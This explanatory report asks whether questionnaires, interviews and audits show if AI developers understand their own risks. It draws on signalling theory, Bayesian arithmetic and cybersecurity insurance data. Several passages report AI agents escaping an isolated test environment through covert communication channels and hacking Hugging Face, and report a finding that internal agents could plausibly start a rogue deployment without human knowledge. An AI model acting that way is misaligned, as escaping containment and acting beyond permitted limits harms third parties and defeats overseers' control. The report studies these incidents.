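# Can interviews and questionnaires reveal whether an AI developer understands its own risks?

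## What would count as understanding, and what instruments claim to detect it?

An AI developer is a company that trains highly capable general-purpose AI models, which learn from large amounts of data and can then write text, produce software or operate a computer. Examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai. Governments, business customers, insurers and rating organisations need to judge how well such a company manages the dangers of what it builds, and they do much of this by sending written questions, rating the company's procedures on a scale or interviewing its staff. Whether the answers reveal any understanding of the risks depends on what understanding means and on what each method can detect.

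*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the possible harms of AI into three kinds. Malicious use includes using a model to commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to "loss of control", where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weakened critical thinking, come from widespread use of the technology. One malfunction occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing at OpenAI. An AI safety group later sued OpenAI over the hack (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

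Other authors list different risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of developers, adds the theft of models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but leaves out economy-wide changes. The choice of list matters because a developer can answer every question about the risks on its own list and still have missed one. When Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories with the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, they found that the policies fully covered only information security.

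### Why outsiders have to ask

Outsiders can't learn most of what they would want to know from the product. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests. Rebuilding a leading model to check would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also run models internally that are more capable than anything they sell.

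Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on models that companies use in-house, accepts that models and the methods for building and testing them are legitimate trade secrets. Developers also withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon, since publishing them would help people do it. But developers disclose little overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers make public, gave an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition changed its criteria, so the two scores are not fully comparable.

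Access to non-public information can change the conclusion about risk. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public facts about how the companies used them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report March* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

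### Four abilities

In this report, a developer understands its risks if it can say how its own systems could cause harm, predict test results, name what it does not know, and act on all three. The definition is based on behaviour because a company has no single mind to examine, and an engineer may know something that the colleague filling in the form does not.

Naming the ways one's own systems could fail is harder than listing general dangers such as weapons, hacking and loss of control, which anyone can do after a little reading. Even a developer that has thought hard about a danger can overlook a way it could arise. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report went well beyond a list and argued at length about the danger of its models automating research and development. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the argument missed the possibility that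 AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

Prediction is a tougher test because the answer does not exist yet. Before running a hacking test on a new model, a team can write down what share of the tasks it expects the model to solve and how sure it is. Calibration is a fairer standard than perfect foresight, because new capabilities sometimes appear without warning and, as Bengio and colleagues stress, researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular output. A team is calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. METR, citing its own earlier research, noted that calibrated answers are hard to get from the kind of survey at issue in Anthropic's report.

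Understanding a risk includes being able to say what one does not know about it and to change decisions accordingly. In 2025, several developers said their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. An assessor can check a case like this because the admission and the changed decision both leave records.

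The last ability is the one that answers alone cannot establish. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of past industrial disasters to AI, argues that a good safety culture makes it more legitimate for staff to raise a risk or refuse to proceed. Whether a warning changes anything depends on who has authority and what the organisation rewards. A safety team might therefore give an interviewer excellent answers while the company releases the model despite the team's warnings. Changes to documents are weak evidence that a company acts on warnings. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public risk report along the lines that the updated review anticipated, which is a good sign about openness to criticism but does not show that the company would change a decision.

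### Understanding and controls can come apart

Controls are the safeguards and procedures a developer has in place, such as tests before release, filters on harmful requests, monitoring, and limits on who can use a model. Controls and understanding need not go together, as four invented companies illustrate.

| | Has the controls | Lacks the controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands its risks** | Alder predicts that its next model will find flaws in banking software. It builds a filter for that use and can say which attacks the filter would miss. | Birch, a team of ten, makes the same prediction about its own model. It cannot afford monitoring, so it keeps the model offline. |
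| **Does not understand its risks** | Cedar copies a rival's tests and filter, and runs them on schedule. It then gives its model a web browser, which the filter does not cover. Nobody notices. | Dogwood publishes a safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them). It wrote the text from a template and runs none of the tests. |

If an assessor asks all four developers whether they have a filter against cyber misuse, Alder and Cedar truthfully answer yes. Birch answers no and scores below Cedar. Dogwood gives whichever answer it prefers. Cedar and Dogwood both engage in performed compliance, which means producing the documents and answers an assessor expects without the understanding or practice behind them.

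Cedar deserves some credit because its copied filter still blocks attacks. But that protection lasts as long as conditions resemble those the rival designed for, and AI developers change their models and products every few months. So an assessor should care about the difference between Alder and Cedar even while both are equally safe.

A written safety analysis may not show how thoroughly a person thought about the risks. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on engineers who use AI to help write safety analyses, describes two tables that can be identical, each listing how the parts of a system could fail and with what effect. One records thorough human reasoning that an AI only formatted, while the other lists failures that an AI suggested and a human accepted without looking for more. The paper therefore advises assessors to ask how the work was done and where each claim came from.

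### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting a developer's assessment of itself: developers have a limited grasp of their own systems and commercial reasons to find them safe. The two problems lead to different kinds of wrong answers.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the honest kind of error. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, with certain safeguards switched off to measure their true abilities. The agents began communicating through an internal software store, which OpenAI had not expected, then escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in it. If an assessor had asked beforehand whether the environment was sealed, an OpenAI engineer could have said yes in good faith and been wrong.

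Better questions might have helped. According to the same report, agents had already used the software store to communicate in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Asking "What has gone wrong in that environment recently?" could have revealed a clue, if the person answering knew about those events.

With a developer that knows its environment leaks and denies it, follow-up questions lose much of their force, because staff can agree on a story. Here the assessor needs evidence that the developer did not select. Brundage and colleagues build this into their proposal, which grades inspections by how much trust they require:

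- **Limited assurance** takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Inspectors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can catch glaring gaps between its policies and its documents.
- **Moderate assurance** takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Inspectors rerun some of the company's own tests and interview staff across departments. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.
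- **High assurance** means years of continuous access, and can catch most concealment.
- **Very high assurance** aims to detect deliberate deception, with checks on the computer hardware itself and unannounced inspections. The authors considered it infeasible when they wrote.

Many real cases will fall between error and deceit. For example, colleagues under deadline pressure can keep their doubts to themselves until the whole team sincerely believes the comfortable answer.

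### The instruments

| Instrument | What goes in | Who scores it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The organisation's own answers to a fixed set of written questions | Usually whoever sent it, often against an answer key | A completed form, sometimes a total score |
| Maturity assessment | Documents, self-ratings and sometimes interviews about each process | The organisation's own staff or a trained assessor | A level for each process, usually from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (continuously improved) |
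| Technical interview | What staff say about how they do the work and why | An interviewer who knows the field | Notes and a judgement, sometimes a rating |
| Audit | Records, systems and test results that the organisation did not choose, often with interviews as well | An outside examiner | A finding on whether the organisation's claims hold up |

Questionnaires are cheap and put the same questions to everyone, which is why the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, uses one for its AI Safety Index. They can also support other evidence. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI completed a written "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR could compare the answers with its own test results, which put it in a stronger position than an insurer with only the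 questionnaire would be.

A maturity assessment looks at how an organisation works: whether it has a process for tasks such as handling incidents, whether staff follow it consistently, and whether anyone measures and improves it. Its value depends heavily on what the assessor looks at. A related exercise, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores developers' published policies in percentages. It gave one company 75% for a strong risk culture because the company's framework has a sentence about embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. The same framework recommends interviewing engineering teams to bring out their "intuitive understandings" and early warning signs, which would be better evidence.

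The advantage of a technical interview is that the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. An interviewer who hears that a model passed its safety test can ask why the pass mark was set where it was and what result would have stopped the release. Cedar's staff would struggle to answer these questions, and an interviewer who did not know what a good answer sounds like would struggle to judge the responses.

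Most audits also include interviews, so the two differ in what else the assessor does. *Assessment method*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, lists three ways of obtaining evidence: examine, interview and test. NIST also grades each by depth and coverage, starting from a basic representative sample. Readers therefore learn little from "We interviewed staff" unless they also know how many people were interviewed, which teams they came from and how deeply they were questioned.

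Audits are not routine, so the weaknesses of the other instruments matter more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes safety audits of whole organisations as uncommon in AI, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that outside checks remain largely limited to narrow technical matters, such as whether a particular model can deceive or hack. Outsiders mostly rely on the company's own answers to questions about the company itself, even where a law obliges it to give them.

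### Two ways to judge an instrument

Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or repeated assessments, give the same score. Two teachers who both give an essay a B are marking it reliably, but if one gives it an A and the other a D, the grade depends more on the teacher than on the essay. Part of this is easy to achieve with yes-or-no questionnaires, because the ticks add up to the same total whoever counts them, but interviewers have to work to score consistently.

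Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that someone measured independently. A driving test has it if people who do well go on to have fewer crashes, according to records the examiner did not influence. Reliability does not guarantee predictive validity. Examiners could all agree on how neatly a candidate parks even if neat parking had nothing to do with crashes.

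Tests of AI models already have this problem. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more dependable models.

Checking the predictive validity of an assessment of AI developers is even harder, because there are few such companies, serious incidents have been rare so far, and the worst harms people fear have not happened. The best available evidence comes from fields with many more organisations and long records of bad outcomes, such as deaths in hospitals and data breaches at companies.

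## How much can an answer tell an assessor in principle?

An answer is evidence of understanding only if developers that understand their risks give it more often than developers that do not. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability that a developer with the understanding gives the answer by the probability that one without it does. If the ratio is 1, the assessor learns nothing from the answer about the developer's understanding, however reassuring it sounds.

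Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer understands its risks, then asks whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. Almost everyone knows the right answer, so suppose that 95% of developers that understand their risks would say yes, and so would 80% of the rest. A yes is then 95/80, or 1.19, times as likely from a developer that understands its risks as from one that doesn't. Among 1,000 such developers, 285 of the 300 that understand their risks would say yes, as would 560 of the other 700. Developers that understand their risks would give 285 of the 845 yeses, so a yes raises the chance from 30% to about 34%.

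An assessor could make a harder request by asking the company to name a test result that surprised it and show what changed afterwards. If 70% of developers that understand their risks could do this and 15% of the rest could, the likelihood ratio would be 4.7, and a success would raise the probability that the developer understands its risks to 67%.

| | Succeed, of 300 that understand | Succeed, of 700 that do not | Chance of understanding after success | After failure |
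|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 285 | 560 | 34% | 10% |
| Hard question | 210 | 105 | 67% | 13% |

As the last column shows, a "no" to the easy question cuts the chance that a developer understands its risks from 30% to 10%, because very few developers that do understand them would say no. So an easy question can help an assessor spot the worst developers, if some of them are honest enough to say no.

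### Why 35 weak answers do not add up

An assessor might try to make up for weak questions by asking a lot of them. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had 35 questions. Many of them offer several options, but suppose a form of the same length had only yes-or-no questions, each as weak as the easy one above.

Answers are easiest to combine using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, gives the rule for a series of tests, which is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio for each result. If each of 35 answers has a ratio of 1.19 (more exactly 1.1875), the ratios multiply to about 409, which raises the odds from 0.43 to roughly 175 to 1. The assessor would be over 99% certain that the developer understands its risks, even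 though each answer alone is very weak evidence.

The multiplication wrongly treats the answers as independent. It assumes that, among developers without the understanding, a yes to one question makes a yes to the next no more likely. If that were true, only about 4 in 10,000 of them would answer yes to all 35 questions. But one skilled compliance writer can produce all 35 answers. The same problem arises with medical tests that tend to err together. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that the accuracy of the second test then depends on the result of the first. For such tests, according to *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis*, the formula that assumes independence "is wrong and will lead to incorrect inferences".

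It takes few such writers to do the damage. Suppose that some share of developers, with or without the understanding, employs a writer who secures a yes to everything, while the others answer independently at the rates given earlier. A perfect form then means much less:

| Share of developers with such a writer | Chance of understanding after 35 yeses |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 88% |
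| 1 in 10 | 52% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% |

A longer form makes matters worse. If one developer in ten has a writer, a perfect score on 70 questions leaves the chance of understanding at 35%, compared with 52% for 35 questions. The reason is that even good companies slip up somewhere on a long form, so a perfect one increasingly points to a writer. By the same logic, a 35-question form with two noes on it would leave the chance at 89%, well above the perfect form. (A cleverer writer would of course put in a couple of noes.)

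An assessor who wants several pieces of evidence needs sources that would not all be wrong for the same reason, such as engineers on different teams who have not coordinated their answers.

### What it costs to give the right answer

A question that only 15% of developers without the understanding would pass differs from one that 80% would pass largely in how hard it is for them to produce the right answer. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the logic for employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is.

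In Spence's example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger ones are worth 2. Education does not make anyone better at the job, but each unit costs weaker applicants 1 and stronger applicants 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A stronger applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the stronger applicants study, so the employer can tell the two groups apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

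If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice. The requirement can also be too low to separate them. Suppose half the applicants are weak, the requirement is 0.4 units of education, and the employer pays 1.5 (the average worth of all applicants) to those who meet it and 1 to those who do not. After the cost of education, weaker applicants are left with 1.1 and stronger ones with 1.3, so everybody studies. The employer learns nothing, but any applicant who stopped studying would be worse off. Spence points out that such prerequisites can be stable even though they "convey no information by virtue of their existence". A safety framework that every developer has to publish could end up like this.

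To reveal understanding, a requirement must cost less for developers who understand their risks better. Making it expensive is not enough, because three units of education would cost too much even for Spence's stronger applicants. If the cost depends mainly on having lawyers and spare cash, the requirement will separate rich developers from poor ones, and a ten-person team like Birch would fail it despite knowing its model's dangers well.

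The effort needed to produce a signal can also change. A well-tailored written application used to take time and thought, which made it a reasonable signal in Spence's sense. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small coding jobs. Before AI writing tools spread, employers valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in a proposal's tailoring as much as a $26 lower bid, and better-tailored proposals did predict whether the worker would complete the job. Afterwards they no longer predicted it. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

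Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it introduced a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters those were. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation on the site instead. This is sensible, since workers cannot change their past record, but it may not recover much of the lost information. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

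Freelance bids are very different from safety documents, and a fluent bid is easier to generate than a correct account of how a particular model could fail. Still, the direction of the effect should worry anyone who judges developers by how well they write.

### When free answers are still informative

Many answers take no money or effort to give, and economists call these cheap talk. They can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Sally, who is applying to a company with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If she would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

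Between these extremes, the two sides want similar but not identical things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that the better-informed side will then reveal only a rough range that contains the truth. If the listener believed precise claims, the speaker would exaggerate slightly. The listener would learn to discount the claims, and the speaker would exaggerate more to compensate. Rough ranges prevent this because the smallest possible lie is to name the next range, which would exaggerate more than the speaker wants.

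The standard version of the model, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, makes it possible to quantify this. Suppose a developer's true level of safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer wants a regulator to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. The most it can credibly convey is whether its level is below or above 0.3. A regulator who hears "below" guesses 0.15, the middle of that band, and one who hears "above" guesses 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like the regulator to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so every developer below 0.3 prefers to admit it. Three bands become possible if the developer wants to exaggerate by only 0.05, but if it wants to exaggerate by 0.25, it can't credibly convey anything.

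The answer to the same question can deserve more or less trust depending on who asks it. A developer that hires testers to find flaws wants them to succeed, at least up to a point, but when it talks to a regulator that can block a release, it may want approval whatever the truth is. As Wolitzky notes, if the speaker always wants the same yes-or-no decision, cheap talk cannot convey any information.

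There may be a way around this when the subject has more than one dimension. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, knows which one the buyer would value more, and wants only to make a sale. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, and an honest answer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer that would never admit to being unsafe might say truthfully whether it is less prepared for cyberattacks or for biological misuse. This works only if the developer is indifferent between the two replies, which it would not be if a regulator would punish one weakness more than the other. Wolitzky also doubts whether results of this type hold after small changes to the speaker's preferences.

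### Three kinds of answer

A careless company can answer a **tick-box** question as easily as a careful one, and both would like the credit. For example, the Future of Life Institute asks whether a company's whistleblowing policy explicitly protects people who report a concern in good faith. All three companies with a listed answer ticked yes, so the question could not distinguish between them.

Penalties for false statements change this somewhat, because they make lying riskier. But they wouldn't apply to Cedar's yes about its copied filter, because that answer was true. They also don't deter a company from giving a wrong answer that it sincerely believes.

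A **published document** can contain both general assurances, which are cheap talk and which AI has made easier to write, and claims that outsiders can check, such as a test result they can reproduce on the released model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which a company can withhold information but cannot lie. Under verifiable disclosure, an omission suggests a poor result, because a developer with a good one would normally want to publish it. That inference is weaker for AI, because even a developer with excellent results may have legitimate reasons for secrecy.

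An **unscripted explanation** comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. An engineer who chose the pass mark for a safety test can easily explain the choice, while a colleague who copied it would have to learn much of the subject to answer follow-up questions. Faking is difficult only if the follow-ups are hard to predict. If an assessor asks every company the same questions, a consultant can sell the answers to the next company.

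What an answer reveals also depends on the listener's knowledge. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) extended Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge applicants directly. Some strong applicants then skip the costly signal, and the better-informed employers hire them anyway. An expert interviewer could likewise recognise Birch's understanding without demanding the paperwork of a large company. But the interviewer would be judging the engineer being interviewed, who may have no say over releases.

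### Too few developers to check the instrument

The percentages used so far are hypothetical. To find the real ones, a researcher would need developers whose understanding is already known by other means. Researchers usually compare scores with later outcomes instead, but the small number of AI developers seriously limits that comparison.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies. Suppose that the scores of nine companies turned out to have a correlation of 0.5 with some later, independent measure of safety. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) That would look like a real success. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

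z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = 0.549

On that scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which for nine companies is 0.408. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.87. The result would be compatible with either an excellent instrument or one that slightly favours the less safe companies.

Only five of the nine companies returned the Institute's survey. With five, the interval for the same correlation runs from −0.68 to 0.96. Excluding zero would take 16 companies, and narrowing the interval to between 0.39 and 0.59 would take about 220, far more than the number training leading models.

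Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats each company as a separate draw from a large population, and the leading developers have a lot in common. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the Institute that Apollo Research had tested their models before release, so anything Apollo missed could affect all three.

Serious accidents, the outcome that matters most, are also rare. If each of nine companies had a 2% chance of one every year, there would be a 40% chance of seeing none at all in five years. Every company would then have the same outcome, so we couldn't test whether the scores predict accidents. The clean record wouldn't prove much either, since it would be compatible with an annual risk of up to about 6% per company.

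A single accident also reveals little about whether a developer understands its risks. In July 2026 the Institute ranked OpenAI first of the nine for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests. That same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during one of the company's tests. The grade may have been wrong, or OpenAI may have had more chances for an accident because it ran more dangerous tests.

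Smaller incidents are more common than disasters, but a developer that looks harder for them will find more, so a careful developer can look worse than a careless one. Assessors could check predictions of test results without waiting for a disaster.

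## Do security questionnaires track how secure an organisation is?

Thousands of organisations have filled in questionnaires about their computer security, and enough of them have suffered attacks that researchers can compare the answers with what happened.

### What the forms ask

Companies usually send a supplier a security questionnaire before trusting it with their data. Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, dates the practice to the late 1990s and says it took off in 2005, when an industry group published a standard form. Standard forms now contain hundreds of questions. One of them, the CAIQ for cloud computing suppliers, consists of yes-or-no questions about security controls (Cloud Security Alliance, *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4*, 2024).

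According to Lee, a questionnaire takes a supplier 5 to 15 hours, and a large supplier can receive hundreds a month. Buyers often do little with the result, and may treat a supplier as secure simply because it returned the form. Lee also cites a figure that only 34% of people who manage supplier risk believe the answers. The figure deserves little weight, because it is secondhand and Lee was writing for Vanta, which sells an alternative to questionnaires. Even buyers who doubt the answers could have a reason to collect them, since a completed form proves that they asked.

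Insurers have more at stake because they pay for the damage. Chubb's (2022) application form for cyber insurance mixes very different kinds of question. One is whether the applicant has a formal information security policy that its lawyers and managers have approved. A yes doesn't show what the policy requires or whether anyone follows it. Dogwood, the invented developer with a safety framework copied from a template, could truthfully answer yes.

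Chubb also asks what percentage of the applicant's computers run software that detects and responds to attacks. This is a better question, but the answer doesn't show which computers lack the software. If the answer is 95%, the other 5% could be spare laptops or the servers that hold all the customer records. The applicant also has to know how many computers it owns. Elsewhere Chubb asks what share of the applicant's equipment is in its inventory, which is hard to answer without some idea of what the inventory has missed.

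A third item concerns patches, the updates that fix security flaws. Applicants state how many days they aim to take to patch flaws of each severity, then describe how well they met those targets in the past 12 months. Anyone can write down an ambitious target, but an honest description of the year's performance requires records, which an insurer could ask to see. The form has no question about which flaws stayed open or why.

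Chubb asks applicants how many people have administrator access, and then why that number is necessary. The second question calls for something close to an unscripted explanation, which is hard to fake. An applicant can't copy the answer from another company with a different number and different systems.

### A wrong answer on an insurance form

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) means logging in with both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Most cyber insurers require it. LoginTC, which sells MFA software, reproduces part of a Travelers form on which applicants tick yes or no to indicate, for example, whether all employees need MFA to read email through a website.

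In 2022 Travelers insured International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The chief executive and a person responsible for network security had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrative or privileged access, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). The law firm Reed Smith (2022) adds that the application materials also covered email, remote access and servers. The $1 million policy started in April, and the company suffered a ransomware attack in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that MFA protected only the firewall.

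Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. Insurance Journal (2022) reported in August that the two sides had agreed to treat it as void from the start, so no court ruled on whether the company had misstated anything, or why. The company may have lied, or someone who had recently set up MFA on a firewall might have ticked the box in good faith, since firewalls have administrators too.

International Control Services had told Travelers about an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, in which the hackers used an administrator's username and password. It said it had since improved its security. If Travelers had followed this up by asking an engineer to log in to a server while someone watched, it could have found the gap before selling the policy. Insurers that check only after an attack will also never learn how many of their other customers gave the same wrong answer but weren't attacked.

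Even honest people report some things much better than others. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared 122 computer users' survey answers with recordings of what they did over six weeks. The two correlated for only a relatively small number of behaviours, most of which involved a specific action that the user had to take regularly. The users were people using computers in everyday life, for whom security is rarely the main task, whereas a security manager filling in a supplier's form is paid to think about security and can look things up. But a manager who answers from memory could be less accurate than the 122 users, because many of the questions are about what colleagues do.

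### Why firms with more defences can report more attacks

The most careful study of whether firms' answers track attacks is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues. It uses an Israeli government survey. Because the law required a reply, 81% of the firms that received the survey responded, 2,020 in all. They reported whether they had each of 20 security measures and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew about security guidance the government had issued in 2017. On average they had 15 of the 20 measures, and 46% had handled an attack.

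Each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an attack, even after adjusting for the firm's size, industry and internet use. This is probably because firms buy protection after an attack. Firms with more to steal may also attract more attacks and protect themselves better. We can't tell whether the measures or the attack came first from a survey that records only what firms have now.

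Gandal and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which should be something that led some firms to adopt more measures but has no other connection to whether they were attacked. They used each firm's answer when asked if it had fully implemented the 2017 guidance. The guidance came out about two years before the attacks in the survey, so firms that followed it had probably acted beforehand.

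The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much each measure reduces the chance of an attack. Firms that reported full implementation had 15.8 measures on average, and 42% of them had handled an attack. The remaining firms had 14.7 measures on average, and 49% had handled one. If the 1.1 extra measures account for the whole difference of 7 percentage points, each measure reduces the chance of an attack by about 6 points. In the full analysis, which adjusts for differences between the firms, the reduction is 4.7 points.

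Gandal and colleagues also looked at six basic measures: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, anti-malware tools, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. For the riskiest firms, which are large, earn a lot and rely on online sales and cloud services, adopting all six cut the estimated chance of an attack from 80% to 42%. This 38-point effect is uncertain (p = 0.09), and its standard error implies a 95% interval from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase.

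The method also assumes that following the guidance affected attacks only through the measures on the list, which is hard to check. Gandal and colleagues interpret a yes about the guidance as a sign that the firm is vigilant. But a vigilant firm may do many other useful things that the 20-item list leaves out, such as reading its security alerts, and the estimated effect of the measures would then include the effect of those things. Vigilant firms probably also notice more attacks, which would bias the estimate in the other direction. The survey counted failed attempts as well as successful break-ins, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack reported harm from it.

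Someone reading a completed questionnaire sees only the answers, so the uncorrected figures matter as much to them as the causal estimate. The table gives the percentage of firms that had handled an attack.

| | Fully implemented the guidance | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **All six basic measures** | 47% | 65% |
| **Fewer than six** | 38% | 41% |

These percentages imply that about 57% of all the firms with the six measures had handled an attack, against 40% of the others. So an insurer that gave discounts to firms reporting all six would have rewarded the group more likely to have handled an attack, even if every firm answered truthfully and every measure worked. To avoid that, the insurer would need to know when and why each firm adopted the measures, and how attractive a target the firm is.

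The answer about the guidance helped distinguish between firms that gave identical answers about the six measures. But only 39% of firms claimed full implementation, which Gandal and colleagues take as evidence that most firms were honest. The firms had little to gain by exaggerating to a statistics office, unlike a supplier hoping to win a contract.

### Which answers went with fewer insurance claims

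Insurance brokers can compare companies' questionnaire answers with insurance records instead of relying on incidents that companies choose to report in a survey. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* combined companies' self-assessments with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, Marsh McLennan divided the probability of a claim or notice among companies that answered no by the probability among those that answered yes, and called the result "signal strength". A signal strength of 2 means that companies answering no were twice as likely to have a claim or notice.

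How much a reader learns from an answer depends on both the signal strength and how many companies give that answer. Suppose a share *p* of companies says yes and the signal strength is *s*. A company that says yes then has 1/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*) times the average risk, and a company that says no has *s* times the risk of one that says yes. The last two columns below apply this to Marsh McLennan's figures, with the average company's risk set to 100.

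| What the company says it does | Share saying yes | Signal strength | Risk after yes | Risk after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tools that automatically enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 | 85 | 472 |
| Sends staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 92 | 162 |
| Aims to patch critical flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 | 79 | 124 |
| Manages administrator rights on individual computers with a dedicated tool | 35% | 2.92 | 44 | 130 |
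| Aims to patch high-severity flaws (one level below critical) within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 | 53 | 115 |

Marsh McLennan's headline finding was that hardening had by far the strongest signal. But almost every company says yes to the hardening question, so a yes reveals little about a company's risk. A no is alarming, though so few companies gave that answer that the exact figure is uncertain. For the question about high-severity flaws, yes is the more informative answer. The quarter of companies that say yes have about half the average risk, while a no means little because three-quarters of companies give it.

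This question is also more revealing than the one about critical flaws, perhaps because most companies try to fix critical flaws quickly, while only a well-run security team can do the same for flaws one level less severe. Oddly, both questions ask only for a target, which is easy to state. The target may have been informative because companies had no particular reason to claim it. If insurers refused cover to companies that answered no, many more would say yes, and the answers would probably become less informative.

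MFA had the weakest results, even though insurers had made it a priority. Companies that required it for remote logins had slightly fewer events, with a signal strength of 1.25. For administrator accounts and sensitive data, the figures were 0.85 and 0.84, so companies that said yes had more events. The figure for companies that said yes to all three was 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA works only when a company uses it everywhere, which is plausible and fits the International Control Services case. But Marsh McLennan compared raw event rates for one question at a time, so its results could be distorted in the same way as the Israeli data. Large or previously attacked companies may be more likely both to use MFA and to have an event.

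Marsh McLennan sells insurance and advises companies on these same controls, so it gains if customers believe that the controls prevent claims. However, it did publish a poor result for one of the industry's favourite controls, which makes its findings more credible. Insurers were also already turning away companies that lacked key controls, so some of the least secure firms would be missing from the claims data. The questions might therefore distinguish secure companies from insecure ones better among companies in general than among those in the data.

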